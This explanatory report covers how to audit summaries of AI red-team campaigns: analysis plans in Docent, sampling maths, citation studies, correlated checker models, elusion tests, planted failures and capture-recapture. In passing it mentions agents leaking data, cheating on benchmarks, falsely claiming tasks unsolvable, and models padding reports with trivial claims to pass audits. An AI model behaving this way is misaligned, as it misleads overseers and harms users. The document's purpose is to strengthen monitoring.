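Docent, a tool made by the non-profit research lab Transluce for analysing records of AI agents' work, separates counting from reading. Many of its users ask a coding agent to do the analysis, and Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that such agents may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or cherry-pick examples. These mistakes aren't visible in the final output, and the agent's log is too long to review comfortably.

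With an analysis plan, the coding agent writes its method as a short program with two kinds of steps. A query step filters, groups or counts records in a database, and gives the same answer each time it runs on the same data. A reading step sends material to a language model with a fixed question. If a query returns 100 transcripts, the model reads each in a separate call. The model can cite specific passages in its answers, and another query can count the answers. A reviewer can see every query and prompt, and require approval before the model reads anything.

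In Transluce's demonstration, a query selected 200 runs that had passed a software-engineering benchmark, and GPT-5.5 read each one for signs of cheating. The query shows that any cheating rate from this sample is a share of successful runs, but someone who saw only the percentage might take it for a share of all runs.

A red team could count its findings in the same way. A reading step would label each transcript, and a query would count the Polish attempts and how many of them leaked an address. The summarizing model would only have to put the result, "3 of 40", into a sentence. If the model did the counting itself, it might read only some of the transcripts, or it might miscount, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it summarized the paper by Liu and colleagues. It also couldn't reliably show which transcripts it had counted, whereas a query can list them and the auditor can run it again.

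Queries can also go wrong, because they repeat any mistakes in the labels and can count the wrong thing, such as attacks instead of attempts. Docent also returns at most 10,000 rows per query, according to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, so a script that downloaded the invented campaign's 20,000 transcripts with one query and then counted them would miss half. Counting inside the query avoids this, because the result is a single row.

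The other risk is that Docent hides metadata, such as a run's settings, from the reading model unless the user includes it. If only the metadata shows whether the safety filter was on, the model can't report that and may guess. Transluce says models are more likely to hallucinate when the transcripts can't answer the question.

Transluce also advises users to ask a model for data instead of asking it to confirm a hypothesis. A model asked whether a repaired agent leaks less than the old one will probably report a difference even if there isn't one. It is safer to have the model label each transcript separately and then compare the counts.

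### Twenty checks on a longer report

A model can lengthen a report at almost no cost, but the auditor's time stays the same. Suppose a report makes *M* claims, of which *k* are false, and the auditor checks *m* of them at random. Each false claim has a probability of *m*/*M* of being among those checked, so it escapes with probability 1 − *m*/*M*. If the false claims escape independently, the chance that all of them do is (1 − *m*/*M*)ᵏ, and the chance of finding at least one is

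1 − (1 − *m*/*M*)ᵏ.

This formula is approximate, because an auditor who never checks the same claim twice does slightly better. For 20 checks on a report of 40 claims, two of them false, the formula gives 75% and the exact answer is 75.6%.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, use the exact version to work out how much a successful check should reassure the reader. If *p* is the share of reports with no false claims and *q* is the chance that a report with false claims passes, then the probability that a report is free of them, given that it passed, is

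*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The table applies both formulas to an auditor who makes 20 checks, assuming that half of all reports have two false claims and the other half have none:

| Claims in the report | Share checked | Chance of finding a false claim, if there are two | Chance that a report that passes has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 80 | 25% | 44% | 64% |
| 200 | 10% | 19% | 55% |

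For the longest report, passing the audit raises confidence only from 50% to 55%. The audit would need about 100 checks to again have a 75% chance of finding a false claim.

Bańka and Chudziak tested this on sets of claims from a fact-checking dataset with known answers. With two false claims in each set and five random checks, the share of sets that passed rose from 22% for sets of 10 claims to 88% for sets of 80. The checks were simulated and error-free, so the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well people would do. It does show that a model can make a report more likely to pass by adding true but trivial statements.

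A longer report will usually have more false claims, which makes it easier to find one. If 10 of a report's 200 claims are false, an auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one, but on average will find only one of the ten. An auditor who finds a false claim should therefore check more of the report instead of just correcting that claim.

The auditor also doesn't have to choose claims at random. If the decision rests on 12 of the 200 claims, the auditor can check all 12 and spend the other eight checks on the remaining 188. The auditor will then find any false claim among the 12, provided they judge it correctly. If both false claims are among the other 188, the chance of finding at least one is only 8%, but those claims matter less to the decision. This works only if the decision really rests on the 12 marked claims, so the decision maker should mark them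 rather than the model that wrote the report. A shorter report is also easier to check, although it may leave out more.

### Citations that nobody opens

Citations can make a report more convincing even if nobody checks them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate their trust in its answers. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though relevant links increased trust more. They checked a citation for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any.

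These were members of the public with little at stake, but people asked to judge accuracy may not check much more often. In the preliminary study *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students given this task hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references on each of nine AI systems. In a survey of experts for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references. A company can deal with this by giving the audit to a named person and recording which passages that person opened.

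The way a report presents its evidence also affects what people catch. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had a language model's explanation. The last column is calculated from the published averages:

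| Evidence shown | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 72% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 65% | about 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 87% | about 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant, but the number of errors people missed differed greatly. The prompt told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, so neutral explanations might do less harm. Still, it is safer in an audit to put the cited passage next to the claim and show a model's opinion only after the auditor has judged the claim.

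*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SVS, or Summary Verification Space, a system for checking summaries of many documents. A model splits each sentence of a summary into claims and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. Clicking on a claim shows the model's reasons and highlights the relevant passages in the sources, which appear as cards on a two-dimensional map. In one example, the sources support a sentence's claim that Hurricane Harvey intensified quickly over warm water but contradict its claim that the storm made landfall as a Category 5.

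Xu and colleagues had 18 people use three versions of SVS, each with a collection of 60 news articles. One version listed the articles, another mapped them by their relation to the summary, and the third mapped them by topic. People got an average of 6.33 out of 10 tasks right with the list and 8.61 with either map. They took about 12 minutes with the list and 8 with the map based on the summary.

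More than half of the improvement came from the two tasks of identifying the topics in the collection and estimating how many articles covered a topic. On the three tasks about whether the sources supported a claim, the layout made no significant overall difference to accuracy. All three versions had the same labels, explanations and highlighted passages, so the study can't show whether those features help people catch false claims. It is better evidence that a map helps people find their way around a collection, though 60 articles is a small collection by red-team standards.

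### When the checker is also a model

A company may want a model to check the claims that its staff don't have time to check. The risk is that this model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the report. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even in a new conversation that didn't reveal which model had written it.

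Checking with a different model should help, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment was small, and the two models together still missed over 40% of the errors.

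Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a different model may add little. They studied two models that judge the same claims, which is slightly different from one model checking another's writing. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

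*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families using one of their methods, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, the average across families, only reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving one model's error rate reduces it to 6.3%. A checker's accuracy may therefore matter more than who developed it. In the experiments, which used 15 open models, pairing models from different families made little consistent difference to how often both accepted a false claim.

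Better models won't necessarily solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Comparing several summaries can also miss errors that the summaries share.

One easy test is to give the checker each claim and its opposite separately, such as "the safety filter was on" and "the safety filter was off". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. When Gorbett and colleagues used this test on written answers from pairs of models, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The test can't catch a checker that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

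A more direct test is to insert 20 false statements into a copy of the report and count how many the checker rejects. The false statements should resemble mistakes that models actually make, such as omitting a condition or using the wrong denominator. If they are all obvious inventions, a checker that misses subtler errors could still get a high score.

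## Checking what the report leaves out

To find omissions, an auditor starts from the transcripts, identifies failures that the report ought to mention, and then looks for them in it.

In the invented campaign, the judge flagged 209 transcripts, including nine of the ten severe failures. The tenth is among the 19,791 transcripts it didn't flag, and any of the nine could still be left out of the report during grouping or writing.

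### Advice from people who check agent logs

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to validate a *scanner*, meaning any program or model that looks for a pattern in transcripts. A red-team judge is a scanner, so the advice applies directly. The contributors come from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, METR and several other organizations. The paper summarizes current practice but doesn't measure how much each step helps.

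The guide recommends that people label a sample from every category the scanner can assign, including cases where it was unsure. If the scanner reports only what it flags, they should also read transcripts it didn't flag. They should read more of the rare but critical types than a random sample would contain. Ideally, they shouldn't know the scanner's verdicts or what result the researcher expects. The team should revalidate the whole set-up whenever it changes the underlying model, because a new model may respond differently to the same instructions.

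Suppose 200 of the campaign's 20,000 transcripts show the agent making a payment or deleting files. A random sample of 300 would include only about three of them, but one person could read all 200 in under seven hours. To estimate a failure rate for the whole campaign, the team would then have to weight the results, counting each of the 200 once and each transcript from a 1-in-66 sample of the rest 66 times.

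The guide's example is a scanner for refusals by agents in hacking exercises. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed clear refusals that were worded differently. A language model did far better, with an F1 of 99.8% on 400 labelled samples. Reading the validation results also showed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, which the definition of a refusal hadn't covered. A high score can't reveal such a gap if the people labelling the transcripts use the same definition as the scanner.

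Dubois and colleagues decided to label a quarter of their dataset. They found the choice difficult and list the right sample size as an open question. A quarter of the invented campaign would be 5,000 transcripts, which would take 167 hours to read.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a team reads *n* random unflagged transcripts and finds no severe failures. If a share *p* of all unflagged transcripts contain a severe failure, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

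If reviewers spend ten hours reading 300 unflagged transcripts and find no severe failures, the upper limit on the rate of severe failures is 1%. One percent of the roughly 19,800 unflagged transcripts is 198, so the result is still consistent with almost 20 times as many severe failures as the campaign contains.

The same arithmetic shows how many transcripts the team would have to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one severe failure:

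| Severe failures among the unflagged transcripts | Transcripts to read | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 10 | 5,100 | 170 hours |
| 1 | 18,800 | 627 hours |

The middle row applies if the judge missed all ten failures. If it missed only one, the team would have to read 95% of the pile. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find a rare failure. It works much better for detecting a judge that fails on a large scale, for example by clearing every attack in Polish.

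The limit also covers only failures that the person reading the transcripts would recognize. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no events were detected, and recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were. If a reader notices only half of the severe failures, 300 clean transcripts give a limit of 2% rather than 1%.

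Li, Sha and Chen (2026) ran this kind of check in *TensorBound*. Language models had screened 7,509 bug reports and security records for a particular type of software failure and rejected 6,729. Two people then read 600 randomly chosen rejections without seeing the models' decisions. They found four mistakes, so the models had correctly rejected 99.3% of the sample.

Four mistakes in a sample of 600 rejections imply about 45 among all the rejections, with a 95% interval of 14 to 111. People confirmed 264 of the reports that the models forwarded, so the models' estimated recall was 85.5%, though it could plausibly have been from 70% to 95%.

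Li and colleagues drew the 600 in three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one mistakes. If they had stopped after the first batch, they would have found no mistakes, but the rule of three would still have allowed for about 100 missed reports. The mistakes were also much easier to find than a severe red-team failure would be, because about one rejection in 150 was wrong, whereas the invented campaign has one severe failure among 19,791 unflagged transcripts.

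### The lawyers' version of this test

In US lawsuits, each side may have to hand over relevant documents from collections too large to read in full. A common check on the search for these documents is the *elusion test*, in which people read a random sample of the documents the search discarded. The *elusion rate* is the share of that sample that is relevant.

A 2023 order in a patent case shows how a low rate can mislead. Philip Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle a dispute over missing emails, explains in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* that one company sampled 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the full set of 662,502 discarded documents would contain about 530 relevant ones. Because the sample turned up only two, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70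 to 2,000. The company had produced 54 documents from the search being tested.

An extra search term then found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. Favro saw this as a reason to doubt the test and ordered the company to review the results of one more search. But the sample covered only 0.4% of the pile, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28 even if the company did everything correctly. The rate was low mainly because almost everything in the pile was irrelevant.

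Most red-team transcripts are likewise irrelevant. Even if the judge in the invented campaign flagged nothing, 99.95% of the unflagged transcripts would be free of severe failures. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about recall from this percentage alone.

Elusion tests also miss documents that a person read and wrongly rejected, if the sample comes only from documents nobody read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates the problem with an invented collection of five million documents:

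| Group | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 90% | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 40% | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2% | 80,000 |

Sampling only the last group and trusting the reviewers' other decisions gives an estimated recall of 76% (250,000 out of 330,000). Sampling all three groups gives an estimate of 37% (225,000 out of 605,000).

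The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, and a 40% error rate among rejected documents is extreme. But a real comparison published in June 2026 by Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave found a similar gap. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, 24 people reviewed a collection of 45,000 documents with software that learned from their decisions. The standard check of discarded documents put recall at 100%. An expert then read 1,000 random documents from the whole collection without knowing how the team had classified them, and this second check put recall at 64%. Reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant, and the standard check did not include those documents.

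The expert could also be wrong. After seeing an AI tool's reasons, the expert reclassified ten documents from irrelevant to relevant. Cameron points out that nobody knows whether the tool corrected the expert or merely persuaded them.

In a red-team campaign, severe failures could be among the flagged transcripts that a person dismissed or in a group with a harmless label. An audit sample should include both, as well as unflagged transcripts. A US court required the equivalent in April 2025, when the judge in a lawsuit over insulin prices rejected a plan to sample only the unread documents and ordered samples from the full collection, according to ACEDS.

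### Planting failures

A team can test the report with known failures instead of searching for unknown ones. For example, it could put 30 transcripts with severe failures into a copy of the campaign, run the whole process and count how many appear in the report. If 24 do, the estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 61% to 92%. The team would need about 250 planted failures to narrow the interval to five points either side.

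The team needs a copy because planted failures change the counts, and nobody should make a release decision from a report that contains invented incidents.

It also needs to follow each planted failure through every step. The results might look like this:

| Stage | Planted failures remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the campaign | 30 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 27 | 3 |
| Still identifiable after grouping | 25 | 2 |
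| Mentioned in the report | 24 | 1 |

The judge loses three failures, but a team that knew only the final count might spend a week rewriting the summarizer's instructions, which could recover at most one.

Planted failures have to resemble real ones, or the 80% will apply only to the planted ones. They should cover the kinds of harm that matter for the release, such as leaks, payments and dangerous instructions, because a process may report one kind reliably but omit another.

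The wording of the planted failures also matters. Dubois and colleagues note that scanners detect explicit signs of misbehaviour better than subtle ones. An agent that says "I have copied the password" is easier to catch than one that quietly adds an outsider to an email's recipients. Suppose 20 of the planted failures are obvious and ten are subtle, and the report includes all the obvious ones but only four of the subtle ones. It includes 80% of the planted failures overall, but if the real failures are mostly subtle, it will include closer to 40% of them.

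Planted failures should also be about as rare as real ones. Thirty copies of the same data leak would quadruple the number of severe failures in the campaign, could easily become one of its main themes, and would pass a frequency cut-off like the one in LOGOS. A summary also tends to keep or omit similar failures together, so 30 of them provide less evidence than the interval suggests. It is better to make ten copies of the campaign and plant three different failures in each.

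A planted failure also has to fit the rest of its transcript. *TripletAD* (2026) tested methods for detecting errors injected into records of AI agents' work. It trained its detectors only on the steps up to and including the error, because an error can affect everything after it. If an agent emails the customer list in turn 9 but the attacker still asks for it in turn 10, the model may treat the email as a mistake in the record. To avoid this, the team can end the transcript at the failure or rerun the attack from that point.

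Using real failures from earlier campaigns avoids much of this work. *HoF-Bench* (2026) does this for software by testing whether models can rediscover 95 real vulnerabilities that AI had found before. Each model makes four passes with background information and four without, and the benchmark counts how many vulnerabilities the model finds at least once. Every item contains a known flaw, so the test measures recall but not precision. Planted failures have the same limit, because if the report mentions something that nobody planted, it may be a false alarm or a real discovery.

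Old failures make a fair test only if nobody used them to write or tune the judge's instructions. Testing with old or invented failures can't show how the process handles a kind of failure the team hasn't thought of.

### Estimating what two readers both missed

Two people can read the same transcripts separately and use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many failures they both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 failures, the second finds ten, and six are the same. The second reader found half of the first reader's 12. If that reader finds about half of all failures, the ten they found are half of the total, so there are about 20:

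12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Between them the readers know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 failures, which leaves about four that neither found.

Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version for small numbers, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here the estimate is 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4 failures in total. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 25, so there could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nine failures that neither reader found.

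The calculation works only if one reader's chance of finding a failure doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice, both readers usually find the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones. Suppose the campaign contains 40 failures, and both readers miss 20 of them because they are in a language neither understands. Of the other 20, one reader might find 12 and the other 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total would then be 20, half the true number, and no one could detect the error from the three counts alone.

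In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed AI agents' recorded actions, between 316 and 353 per run, while interrupting the software that kept two of the logs. The same outages hit both logs, and an estimate based on the two was on average 54 actions too low. Its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. The intervals were typically less than four actions wide, so the estimates looked precise.

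Adding a record of the system's final state, such as what the agents had changed and sent out, solved most of the problem. This record also missed actions, but for a different reason: later actions had overwritten or undone them. With this third record, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

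The experiment was about lost log entries rather than careless reading, but the same arithmetic applies. Two runs of the same model with the same prompt would probably be a poor pair of readers for a red team, because they are likely to miss the same things. A person and a model are a better pair. When the team tests an agent, it can also compare the report with the final state of the test system. If 14 emails left the system and the report accounts for 13, someone should look for the missing one.

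The estimate can also be too high when the two readers look for different things, because they will share few findings even if each is thorough. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, two programs extracted citations between mathematical results, one by label and the other by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, partly because an author needs to use only one of the two. Red teams would have a similar problem if one person read for privacy failures and the other for dangerous instructions. Readers who describe the same failure differently can also appear to have found two failures, so the team should match findings by transcript number.

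### Changing one fact in the source

The methods so far look for failures that the report leaves out entirely. A report may also mention a failure but omit a condition, such as the safety filter being off. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests for this by changing the source and keeping the summary the same.

The method takes a source, a summary and one fact from the source. A language model calculates how likely the summary is, word by word, given the source. Someone then replaces the fact in the source with a plausible alternative, for example by changing "the filter was off" to "the filter was on", and the model recalculates the likelihood of the same summary. If the summary mentions the filter, it should now be much less likely. If it doesn't, the change should make little difference.

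More exactly, the score is

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′),

where *S* is the summary, *X* the original source, *X*′ the altered source, and ℓ the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. A small Δ suggests an omission. The best version of the method averages Δ over as many as three different replacements.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested it on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a particular fact and the other was the same except for that fact. In one pair, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" became "a large share of primary schools". The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen summary without its fact gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary with its fact. Guessing gives 0.5. The results with four small open models were:

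| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Averaging over several replacements | 0.764 to 0.825 |
| One replacement | 0.713 to 0.779 |
| Deleting the fact | 0.731 to 0.787 |
| Using a replacement meant for another summary | 0.533 to 0.553 |
| One replacement, after subtracting the effect of harmless rewording | 0.591 to 0.624 |
| Best method that reads only the summary and the fact | 0.640 |

The fourth row is encouraging because it shows that the method responds to the right fact and not to just any change in the source. But the fifth row shows that rewording a fact without changing its meaning also made the summaries less likely. After the researchers subtracted this effect, most of the method's advantage over guessing disappeared. A report might therefore appear to leave out a condition that it states in its own words.

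The comparison with the last row doesn't show that a current model would do badly if asked directly whether the summary contains the fact. The competing methods also used small models, and several were the researchers' own adaptations. Twelve of the 80 pairs had construction defects, though removing them barely changed the results.

For red-teaming, the main limitation is that the method can test whether a report mentions a fact, such as the filter, only after someone has identified that fact as important. A person can then often just look for it in the report. Looking for five conditions for each of ten severe failures means 50 checks, which would take an hour or two. COVERAGE-TRACE could become useful if a team had thousands of conditions to check, but it needs a model that provides word-by-word probabilities, and the test used excerpts of only 3,500 characters.

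### Forty hours for one campaign

Suppose a team has 40 hours to find out what the report on the invented campaign leaves out. Transcripts take two minutes each. The team could divide the time like this:

| Task | Hours | Possible result | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people separately read all 209 flagged transcripts | 14 | Each finds eight severe failures, seven of them the same | They have probably found nearly every severe failure that the judge flagged |
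| One person reads about 200 more transcripts that a different judge flags | 7 | One more severe failure | The first judge missed at least one, and the report has to include it |
| One person reads 300 random transcripts that neither judge flagged | 10 | No severe failures | At 95% confidence, fewer than about 200 of the unflagged transcripts contain one |
| The team plants 30 failures in copies of the campaign and traces them | 7 | 24 appear in the reports | The process reports about 80% of failures like these, and plausibly anywhere from 61% to 92% |
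| One person looks for every known severe failure, and its conditions, in the report | 2 | All ten are there | The report mentions every severe failure that the audit found |

The people reading transcripts shouldn't see the judges' ratings or each other's notes. No time is set aside for COVERAGE-TRACE because the last task checks the same things more reliably at this scale.

The second judge is the most efficient way to look for the tenth failure. If it also has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first judge's, there is a 90% chance of finding the failure in those seven hours. Judges often share errors, so the real chance is lower. Ten hours of random reading would give about a 1.5% chance of finding that failure.

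The random sample is still worth the time because it doesn't depend on either judge. If both judges miss the same kind of attack, leaving 200 severe failures unflagged, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding even one would imply about 65 among the unflagged transcripts. The team should then find out why the judges missed it, fix the judges, and rerun them on the whole campaign, instead of just adding one finding to the report.

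The planted failures give a much tighter estimate. If the judge flags 27 of the 30, its recall is about 90%, so the nine real failures it flagged suggest a total of about ten. If its recall is only 73%, the low end of the 95% interval, they suggest about 12. Unlike the estimate from the random sample, this one assumes that the planted failures are as hard to detect as the real ones.

If the team has only ten hours, one person should read the 209 flagged transcripts and spend the remaining time checking whether the severe failures appear in the report. This would miss any failures the judge missed, but it would recover those lost in grouping and writing, where most of the losses in the invented campaign occur.

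Even the full 40 hours wouldn't justify saying that the campaign contained no other severe failures. If the release depends on that claim, someone has to read the remaining 19,000 or so transcripts, which would take about 16 weeks. The company could also limit what the agent is allowed to do, so that a failure the audit missed would cause less harm.
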